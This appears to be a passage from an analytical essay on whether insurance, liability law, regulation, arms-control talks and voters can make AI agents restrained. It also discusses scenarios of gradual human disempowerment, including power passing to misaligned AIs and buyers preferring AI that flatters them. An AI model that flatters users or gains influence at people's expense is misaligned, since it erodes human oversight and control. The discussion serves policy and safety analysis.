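*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November, AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most clients hadn't checked their cover. An exclusion gives a solvent firm more reason to restrain its agents only if the firm knows it is uninsured and so expects to bear any loss itself. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risk, said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies had not bought AI-specific policies. A small company without such a policy may go bankrupt if one of its agents causes a large loss, leaving the victim without full compensation.

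Insurers mainly fear many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company, but could not price a fault in a widely used model that led to thousands of simultaneous claims. Better behaviour by one deployer would do little to reduce that risk if the fault lay in a model it had bought from someone else.

Some firms do sell cover for agents. In Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), the specialist insurer Armilla said it tests models for weaknesses and checks a client's risk management against international standards before agreeing to a policy. It refuses to cover anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health. Munich Re covers both companies that design AI models and companies that use them. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the San Francisco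 startup Harbor plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions and carry the remaining risk with its own money.

Harbor's plan comes close to meeting Shavell's condition, because an insurer that watches every action can see how careful an agent is. It could charge restrained agents less, which would reduce or even reverse their disadvantage. But an insurer benefits financially only from preventing harm it might have to pay for. If nobody can sue over an agent's effect on strangers, preventing that effect saves the insurer nothing, so the client gets no discount for it.

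### Why diffuse harm escapes

Suppose unconstrained agents cost ten million people $5 each. The total is $50 million, as in the first example, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $5. Victims can combine their claims, but they must first find out that they lost money and what caused the loss.

A lawsuit can succeed even when many people were harmed. In July 2026 a judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had taken from pirate collections. The settlement covered nearly 500,000 works and paid roughly $3,000 for each, according to Reason's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement Sets a Bad Precedent* (2026). The works were on a list, their owners could be traced, and the same act had wronged all of them. There is no such list of the people whom an agent's actions make slightly poorer or more misinformed.

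Proving the cause can be impossible even when everyone agrees that harm occurred. In a civil case, a victim usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. If five firms run similar agents and each causes a fifth of the damage, the chance that any particular firm harmed any particular victim is 20 percent. Every victim would lose against every firm, so p would be zero for all five. When women couldn't tell which company's pills had injured them, some American courts divided the damages among manufacturers by market share. But those women could show which drug was responsible, while someone who holds more extreme views after years online would struggle to show that an AI system was the cause at all.

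The EU directive also limits how long victims have to claim. The right to compensation generally expires ten years after a product goes on the market, or up to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, according to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products*. Agents that gradually weaken a profession or a local newspaper could do much of their damage before anyone has a claim, and the directive would not cover that kind of damage.

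A government can sue without identifying a badly injured victim. California's claim against OpenAI relies on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. If the claim succeeds, other states may bring similar claims over subtler harms. But California's case is unusually clear because the attack had a known date and a named target, and the developer had published its own account. A state suing over recommendation systems that radicalize people would have none of this evidence at the start.

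## Can law bind every competitor, including states?

A statute can require restraint from every firm in a market on the same day, whereas lawsuits reach one firm at a time, usually after the damage is done. Under a statute, no firm has to fear being the only careful one, as each did in the two-firm payoff table. Careless agents would then lose their advantage, whatever customers thought of them.

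Suppose the careful box-moving robot still earns 9 points a job and the careless one 10, and the law fines the careless robot's owner f points for each breach that inspectors prove. If the careless robot commits one breach per job, care pays when:

m × d × f > 1

Here m is the share of breaches that the law's definition of harm covers, and d is the share of those covered breaches that inspectors find. With a complete definition and a one-in-five chance of detection, the fine must exceed 5 points. If the definition covers only half the breaches, the fine must exceed 10. If customers can buy from a seller the law doesn't reach, no fine is high enough, because that seller's robot keeps all 10 points. So a binding rule works only if officials can measure restraint, find breaches, and stop outside rivals from undercutting the firms that comply.

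### What AI laws required in late 2026

The best-known AI laws of 2026 required oversight, safety plans, audits and reports, but none set a general limit on how much an agent may change the world beyond its task.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can monitor, override and stop them. Article 9 requires developers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights as far as is technically feasible. When a system screens job applicants, this protects the applicants, who never chose to use it. But the high-risk list covers fields such as hiring, credit and policing, not travel booking, so neither article would help a hotel if a travel-booking agent flooded its booking desk with messages. Human oversight is also a fairly weak protection for outsiders, because the overseer usually works for the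 deployer.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. A package of amendments moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued that the technical standards firms needed weren't ready, and that simpler rules would make European companies more competitive. The first argument is good, since a firm can't comply with a duty that nobody knows how to measure. The second is weaker, because the Act covers anyone who sells into the EU, so American and Chinese developers would have faced the same duties there. The delay mainly helps European firms that would otherwise have sold one compliant version of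 their product everywhere, and small ones whose compliance costs are large relative to their sales.

In the United States, the states have gone further than the federal government. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits, which should raise d, the chance of finding a breach. But an auditor can only compare a company's conduct with some standard. If a developer's safety plan doesn't cover strangers' property, the developer can pass its audit even if its agents damage a good deal of that property.

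On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord, so any caution it produces is still voluntary. Stronger federal rules looked unlikely that autumn. Trump has declared that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

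### Does the strictest rule spread, or do firms avoid it?

One jurisdiction's strict rules can sometimes shape what companies do worldwide. In her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford used that term for companies' frequent choice to follow EU rules outside the EU. They do so when the European market is too large to abandon and maintaining separate versions of a product would cost more than making every version comply.

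Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year in profit in Europe and $300 million elsewhere, and European law requires an impact penalty that cuts profit by 10 percent wherever the developer applies it. Leaving Europe would cost $100 million a year, and applying the penalty everywhere would cost $40 million. Selling an agent with the penalty in Europe and one without it elsewhere would cost $10 million plus the expense of maintaining two versions. The developer would therefore adopt the European rule worldwide only if that expense exceeded $30 million a year.

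A developer can set a different penalty weight for each market at almost no expense. The Brussels effect is more likely if the restraint comes from training, because a second version then needs its own training and testing. Developers already vary their limits by customer. The US Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy, according to a court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Other developers withhold models from a market. In July 2024, Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release a new model in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable.

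Askell and colleagues worried that AI companies would move abroad to escape regulation. Moving helps a firm avoid rules about how it trains and tests its models, but not rules about what it sells, which apply wherever its headquarters are. A developer that publishes its model's weights is harder to regulate, because anyone in Europe can then run an unconstrained agent on their own computer. Inspectors would have to check thousands of users instead of a few companies.

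Regulation can also protect the companies that are already ahead. An annual audit that costs $2 million takes 0.02 percent of revenue from a company with $10 billion in sales, and 20 percent from one with $10 million. In October 2026 OpenAI wrote to California's governor in support of mandatory annual audits and "effective shutdown controls", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such a law would appeal both to a company that wanted to be careful without falling behind its rivals and to one that wanted fewer rivals. In a paper the following month, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called technical kill switches redundant. If she is right, the shutdown requirement OpenAI supported would have changed little.

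A rule's design is probably a better guide to its effects than its supporters' motives are. A fine proportional to the damage an agent does costs a small developer no more per job than it costs a large one. The cost of an audit depends much less on sales, so small developers pay more per job. Legislators can exempt small developers from audits, but those developers can then sell unconstrained agents.

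The EU's AI Act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These systems include some of the agents that could have the worst side effects.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments buy agents as well as regulate them, and in 2026 the US government used its legal powers against a developer that kept limits on its product. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Two months later, the department insisted on using Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

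The Pentagon held that private vendors should not dictate how it uses technology it has acquired. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes operational decisions, but said current AI is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. At the end of February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Until then, the government had reserved that label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

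Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Her ruling still allows the Pentagon to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the court to reconsider in October and that the government opposed the request on November 18. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably rehear the case, because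 it has reversed similar pro-government rulings three times since 2018.

The Washington ruling matters more for impact-penalized agents. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges said the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing work the contract allowed. They did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said the law depends on what a supplier does, not why.

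An impact penalty is a restriction of this kind, but more general than Anthropic's. A military customer couldn't list in advance what a penalized agent would decline to do, so the fear that persuaded the judges would apply more strongly. If the ruling stands, American developers of restrained agents may have to remove the penalty from military versions or give up military work. But the ruling concerns only Defense Department work. Judge Lin also found that the department's risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of Anthropic's technology that the company could have corrected if asked.

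Anthropic's losses went far beyond the original contract. The company says it lost billions of dollars in business because of the blacklisting, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. That is a litigant's own estimate, but a large loss is plausible because the designation under the law at issue in California directed military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. An ordinary customer who dislikes a careful agent can only stop its own purchases.

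OpenAI stated publicly in July that its Defense Department contracts allowed no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. If that is accurate, the department accepted limits from OpenAI that look much like the ones it punished Anthropic for. The difference in treatment may come from the exact wording, from whether the limits are written into the contract or built into the model, or from Anthropic's public criticism, which is the explanation Judge Lin accepted. Whatever the reason, competition for military contracts had not eliminated such limits, so the dispute does not fit the argument for erosion neatly.

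Some members of the public took Anthropic's side. TechCrunch reported in *Anthropic's Claude rises to No. 1 in the App Store following Pentagon dispute* (2026) that Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store after the dispute broke out. Outside parties filed 15 briefs, according to Anthropic's petition. Downloading a free app is an easy way to show support, though, and Americans who object to mass surveillance of Americans are partly protecting themselves. Their reaction is weaker evidence of whether they would make sacrifices to protect strangers abroad.

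### Why armies move towards autonomy

An autonomous weapon uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) cites a growing number of reports that armed forces are testing and deploying such weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflict zones, although they are not widely used.

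Each step towards autonomy removes some human involvement that requires time, staff or a radio link. An enemy can make a remotely piloted drone useless by jamming its radio link, but a drone that can finish the mission alone keeps working. In Ukraine, operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Manufacturers there expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, while people continue to decide on strikes. China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an adversary does, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on its recommendations.

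How much human control weakens an army depends heavily on the weapon. The US struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war in 2026, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. At two minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 33 hours of work, which two people on duty at all times could finish in a day. At an hour per target, the army would need about 42 people on duty at all times. A large military could staff either, which suggests that requiring serious human review of planned strikes wouldn't reduce its fighting power much. The same requirement would make a drone useless when the link to its operator is jammed, and it would slow a defence against missiles that arrive within seconds.

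States also have more to lose than firms, because a company that falls behind can copy the winner next quarter, while an army that loses a war may not get another chance. A government may therefore remove human checks even when it thinks the advantage of doing so is small, if it expects its enemies to remove theirs.

### Five days in Geneva

No legislature can impose a rule on rival states, so those states have to agree to bind themselves. The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. If each party independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a proposal, all 128 would accept it only about 28 percent of the time.

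UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The convention's parties met in Geneva from November 16 to 20, and by the middle of the week Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, wanted to finish a treaty within a year.

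Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft became weaker. He writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but his account is specific. The opening proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday this had become a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight it became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The parties now have two years to elaborate an instrument that may not be legally binding.

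Russia led the resistance, but other military powers didn't want binding law either. An earlier draft required a person to verify targets identified by AI before a strike, but American and Russian delegates removed that requirement in September. RBC-Ukraine, relaying The Guardian, lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a new binding law, though it says European countries and NATO members supported or were open to a protocol. Diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegation looked for a compromise in November while the Russians deliberately stalled.

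China was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to support one. That is encouraging if China means it, but China commits itself to very little by supporting a treaty that Russia will block. Ukraine's support is harder to dismiss because it is fighting a war in which autonomous drones could help it.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Such a treaty can be strict because reluctant states stay out, but their restraint matters most to everyone else.

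Countries that have followed a treaty for years may still leave it when a rival outside it becomes threatening enough. Russia never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. After it invaded Ukraine, the members nearest to Russia grew less willing to fight without mines, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the treaty. An agreement on autonomous weapons that left out Russia or the US would likewise come under most strain when a member felt threatened.

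### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

An agreement between the two leading AI powers would need only two signatures. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

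After Trump met Xi Jinping in China in November, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentions this. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower commitment, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Either army could take "involved" to mean that a person approves every strike, or that a person picks an area and lets a swarm of drones find its own targets there. Neither government has said how the other could check its compliance. At the Geneva conference, the US pointed to the conversation with Xi but still declined to support a binding treaty.

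The incident channel is more modest and more likely to work. If an American agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, both governments would benefit from knowing quickly that it wasn't an attack. Neither would have to give up a capability, but both would have to reveal something about their systems. Broadband Breakfast reports that Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official now at OpenAI, advised American negotiators to watch what information they could expect in return for what they shared.

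### Would commanders choose restraint anyway?

Armies may well reject the most reckless systems without any law, because a commander can't plan around a weapon without knowing what it will hit. In 2003, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required that autonomous weapons go through rigorous testing and that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a treaty, also describes these weapons as unpredictable, unlike a bullet that follows a known path.

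This is a good argument about harm to the army itself, which will replace a weapon that attacks its own side, just as people will replace a robot that breaks their vase. It is a weaker argument about harm to civilians, because a predictable weapon can still do enormous damage to everyone near the target. An enemy can also learn how a predictable weapon behaves and exploit it.

Arms control offers more hope of binding outsiders, at least where each side could check on the other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's forces destroy nearly 2,700 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the US withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. The 1972 convention on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. The two cases differed in many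 other ways, but they fit the condition that a rule needs some means of finding breaches.

Restraint in an AI agent is much harder to inspect than a missile. A drone that waits for human approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner can remove the approval requirement with a software update after the inspectors leave. Inspectors could ask for logs of past approvals, but they couldn't tell from a log whether the person who approved a strike had looked at the target. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but it wouldn't make the agents that armies already have any more careful.

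Effective inspection can be a reason to refuse an agreement. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states often can't find a level of monitoring that would reveal cheating without exposing military secrets. Inspectors can judge an agent's restraint only by running it, and a rival that watched those tests would learn a good deal about how to defeat the agent.

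## Would any of these forces protect human influence over society?

Customers, courts and legislatures can restrain AI agents only because people have money to spend, the right to sue and votes to cast. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could slowly weaken these powers even if no AI system tried to seize control. This is an extreme case of a diffuse effect, because each decision that passes from people to an agent reduces everyone's influence by too little for anyone to complain.

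### Why institutions might stop needing people

Firms and governments now serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, desert or refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this dependence, as well as explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice. A state that could tax AI companies and police its streets with machines would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content.

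Competition drives the process, because a firm that insists on strict human oversight works more slowly than one that lets AI decide, and so loses ground. Ministries and media companies face the same pressure. According to the paper's summary, "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." Governments might come to treat human decision-making as "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized". These are premises 3 and 4 of the argument for erosion, applied to human involvement in general.

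Culture could change in a similar way. An ideology that stopped its followers from working or feeding themselves used to die out with them. If AI does the work, such an ideology can keep spreading.

People could lose influence without losing their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that unaided workers will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the people in those teams let the assistant make the value judgments, and the teams still outcompete unaided workers because they are faster, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values.

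### Who would end up with the power?

Published critics mostly accept that AI could take power away from most people, but doubt that everyone would lose it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that people own the capital. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners, who can compete by letting their AI systems make money unsupervised. A small fraction of humanity would then be very rich, and its spending would still influence which culture gets made. A reader commenting on the paper's forum post likewise expects power to concentrate in some humans, or in plainly misaligned AIs.

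*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions how hard the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would compete. If alignment works, they can ask truthful AI advisers where events are heading. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. The notes include a guess that total disempowerment despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. According to the notes, handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be an improvement, since human leaders are often selfish or incompetent.

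Owning capital may protect people less than this suggests. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* uses an analogy of monkeys that have human advocates and own index funds. Other humans care only about their own growth and keep outbidding the monkeys for forest land. The monkeys eventually have to sell, and then go broke paying rent. Property protects its owner only while its value grows about as fast as the bidders' wealth and the law keeps enforcing the owner's rights.

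Solving the technical problem of alignment wouldn't remove all the pressure either. Even if an AI system is perfectly aligned, someone has to spend time and money establishing that it is. This is an alignment tax, because a developer who waits for good evidence falls behind one who releases a system as soon as it seems safe.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also makes the strongest case it can for the other side, and finds it more convincing than expected. In that scenario, about 20 developers sell frontier models and hundreds of firms adapt them. Buyers prefer AI that flatters them or gives them an edge over other people. Cautious investors have to use systems they distrust to keep their share of the economy, and they become a shrinking minority.

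The prospects for restrained agents depend heavily on which side is right. If everyone loses, the people in charge have a selfish reason to agree on limits. The critics expect the owners of AI to win, which would remove that reason, and those owners decide whether their agents run with a penalty. The critics' scenario is therefore less alarming for humanity as a whole, but it makes voluntary restraint less likely.

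### How firms can automate away their own customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses an economic model to show how competition can lead firms to a result none of them wants. In the model, workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings in wages, but the worker then spends less, and all the firms in the industry share that loss.

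Suppose two identical firms can each save $20 by automating a job, and each laid-off worker then spends $30 less on the industry's products. The firms split sales equally, so each loses $15 in sales per layoff. A firm that automates alone gains $5, and its rival loses $15. If both automate, each saves $20 but loses $30 in sales, ending up $10 worse off. Yet each firm is $5 better off automating than not, whatever the other does. The firms therefore face the prisoner's dilemma again, and foreseeing the loss doesn't help them escape it.

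With ten firms, each bears only $3 of the $30 in lost demand, so the private advantage of automating rises to $17. All ten therefore automate, and each ends up $10 worse off. A single firm owning the whole industry would bear the full $30 and keep the worker. In general, if s is the saving per job, ℓ the lost demand and N the number of firms, a firm automates when s is greater than ℓ/N, but the firms gain as a group only when s is greater than ℓ.

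In the full model some jobs are harder to automate than others, so firms choose a share of jobs to automate:

share each firm chooses = (s − ℓ/N) / k

share that would suit them all = (s − ℓ) / k

Here k measures how quickly the remaining jobs get harder to automate, and both shares must lie between 0 and 1. The lost demand ℓ is the wage, multiplied by the fraction of pay that laid-off workers don't recover and by the fraction of income that workers spend in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with AI that costs 30 percent of a wage, workers who recover 30 percent of lost pay, and half of income spent in the industry. For a wage of $100, s is then $70 and ℓ is $35. Setting k at $100 gives these results:

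| Firms in the industry | Jobs automated | Extra profit per original job | Workers' income per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6.13 | $75.50 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4.59 | $63.25 |
| 7 | 65% | $1.63 | $54.50 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | $51.00 |

In the most competitive industry, firms automate twice as many jobs as would be best for them as a group, and competition eliminates the entire gain. Owners and workers both end up worse off than they would if all the firms automated less.

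Better AI makes this worse. If AI also produces more per job than a person does, each firm hopes to gain market share by automating faster, but when they all do so, their shares stay the same.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge each policy by whether it closes the gap between what firms choose and what would suit them jointly.

| Policy | Effect on the gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on each automated job | Closes it | The firm pays for the sales its rivals lose |
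| Retraining or wage insurance | Narrows it | Laid-off workers keep more of their spending |
| Compulsory profit-sharing with workers | Narrows it | Some profit returns to the industry as spending |
| Agreement among some of the firms | Narrows it while it lasts | Members ignore the loss to outsiders, and each gains by cheating |
| Universal basic income | None | It adds the same amount to sales whether or not a firm automates |
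| Tax on profits | None | It takes the same share of profit either way |

The right tax is ℓ × (1 − 1/N), the part of the lost demand that falls on rivals. In the two-firm example it is $15, which turns the $5 gain from automating alone into a $10 loss. If AI also produces more per job, the tax has to be higher. A country that imposed the tax alone might push automation abroad, and any national rule on AI agents has the same problem with outside competitors.

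These results depend on strong assumptions. The model has one industry, one period and identical firms, and in its basic form the owners spend nothing on the industry's products. Falling wages, new firms and spending by owners change the size of the gap but generally don't close it. If laid-off workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little rather than too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think the real problem is probably larger than in their model. That is open to doubt, because building data centres and power plants, which they mention, also creates well-paid work. They accept that layoffs aren't yet large enough for the effect to be visible.

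The trap might also slow the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) says that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Firms that had destroyed much of their own demand would have less money to spend on further automation.

### What an owner gains by leaving people in charge

An agent penalized for reducing human influence would put its owner in a similar position. Suppose the penalty costs the owner $10,000 a year and preserves influence that ten million people together value at $1 million. The total benefit is a hundred times the cost, but the owner, as one of the ten million, gets 10 cents of the benefit and pays the whole $10,000.

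The incentive here is much weaker than in the layoff model. In that model, the firms in an industry together bear all the lost demand, so they would all be better off with the tax if they got the revenue back. The loss of public influence falls almost entirely on people outside the industry, and the firms might even benefit from it. Reducing the number of firms wouldn't help, because a monopolist's share of the loss would still be about 10 cents.

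Loss of human influence is a diffuse harm, so buyers, plaintiffs and insurers have little reason to offset the competitive disadvantage of impact-penalized agents. A lawsuit would be even harder to win than for other diffuse harms, because the law usually doesn't recognize a loss of influence as an injury.

The impact measures that researchers have tested might not protect human influence even if every developer used them. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), for example, compares each action with waiting one step. If a company puts an agent in charge of hiring, the agent already has that authority and would still have it after waiting, so the penalty for holding it is zero. AUP would discourage the agent from taking more power, but in the process that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, people mostly hand power over. This is an inference from the formula, and no known experiment has tested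 it.

To protect human influence, a penalty would have to measure what people can do, and its designers would have to decide whose influence counts. For example, an agent that helps tenants challenge their rent gives the tenants more influence and their landlord less.

### Could voters insist on limits?

People who would never pay for such an agent themselves might well vote to require it. Suppose a thousand firms each run the agent above. The penalties cost $10 million a year in total, or $1 per person if the firms pass it on in prices, and each person gets $100 worth of preserved influence in return. No buyer can get that result alone, but a legislature can by requiring every firm to use such an agent.

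Kulveit and colleagues discuss limits on AI's role but regard them as stopgaps, because the competitive pressure remains. A country that keeps people in its factories and ministries has to worry about falling behind rivals that replace them with AI. The limits also depend on the human influence they are meant to protect, since voters can enforce them only while the state still answers to voters. People probably have the most leverage while employers and armies still need their work.

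*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recommends nearly the opposite timing. It argues that because this risk develops slowly, people can watch it happen, understand it better than they do now and use powerful AI to respond. That advice is sensible for harms that leave people able to respond, but much riskier when the harm is the loss of that ability. Better information also may not be enough, since governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades and their joint response remains inadequate. Coordination on AI may be easier because far fewer states and companies lead in AI than burn fossil fuels, although the treaty talks in Geneva showed how much a few unwilling states can block.

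### A personal AI for everyone

Another proposal is to give each person an AI representative that negotiates, watches for threats and argues on that person's behalf. Kulveit and colleagues recommend AI delegates, among other measures. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests such representatives could fix many of the problems with overseeing an automated state.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks personal AI representatives would help only marginally. He asks readers to imagine that people hold 60 percent of the agency in the world, corporations 20 percent and states 20 percent. If people get AI representatives, corporations and states will have them too, and can buy more computing power for theirs. Corporations now rely on human brains to think, so a clever individual can sometimes outwit one. Kulveit expects a cheap personal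 model to lose to a corporate model running on the best hardware.

He also expects a corporation's AIs to coordinate better, since they share information and a goal, while millions of personal AIs each serve a different user. He would rather have institutions built to strengthen individuals, something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. These views are judgments rather than research findings. Kulveit says there is still no real theory of how unequal intelligence affects bargaining, and his group had to cut almost all of its experiments on this for lack of funding.

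In the layoff model, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that AI agents bargaining for workers could win severance pay, which would discourage some automation. But the rest of the lost demand falls on rival firms, which have no part in the negotiation, so an agent can serve its own user well and still leave out most of the people a deal affects.

Once a user's labour is worth little, a representative has only the user's votes and property to bargain with, so people with the least property would benefit least from having one. An impact penalty such as AUP could weaken representatives further, because it penalizes an agent for gaining bargaining power. A restrained representative may then do badly against a company's unconstrained one, which would give even people who want powerful agents restrained a reason to switch off the penalty in their own representatives.

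Representatives would probably be more useful for finding harm than for bargaining. An AI that read every decision a city's agents made could notice that residents had stopped winning appeals. It could also combine thousands of small complaints with very little effort, which would help reveal harm that is spread across many people.

### Paying for a person

Some buyers want human involvement for its own sake. Parents may prefer a human teacher, and concertgoers a human violinist. The buyer benefits directly, so a market can supply this involvement without help from courts or regulators. Kulveit and colleagues also count boycotts and purchases based on values among the ways people influence the economy now.

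This preference gets more expensive as AI gets cheaper. If a human lesson costs $100 and an AI lesson costs $30, a parent pays $70 extra for a human teacher. If the AI lesson falls to $5, the parent pays $95 extra. Parents who want a human teacher but have lost their wages to automation may not be able to afford either amount.

These purchases also protect particular jobs more than they protect influence. Buying concert tickets helps keep musicians employed, but it gives the audience no say in how a bank's agents decide on loans. When buyers want a person to make the decision, they can't easily tell whether one has. A hospital could truthfully advertise that a doctor signs every treatment plan, even if no doctor there had ever changed one. Claude Code's users approved almost all of its permission requests, and a professional reviewer under time pressure might do much the same.
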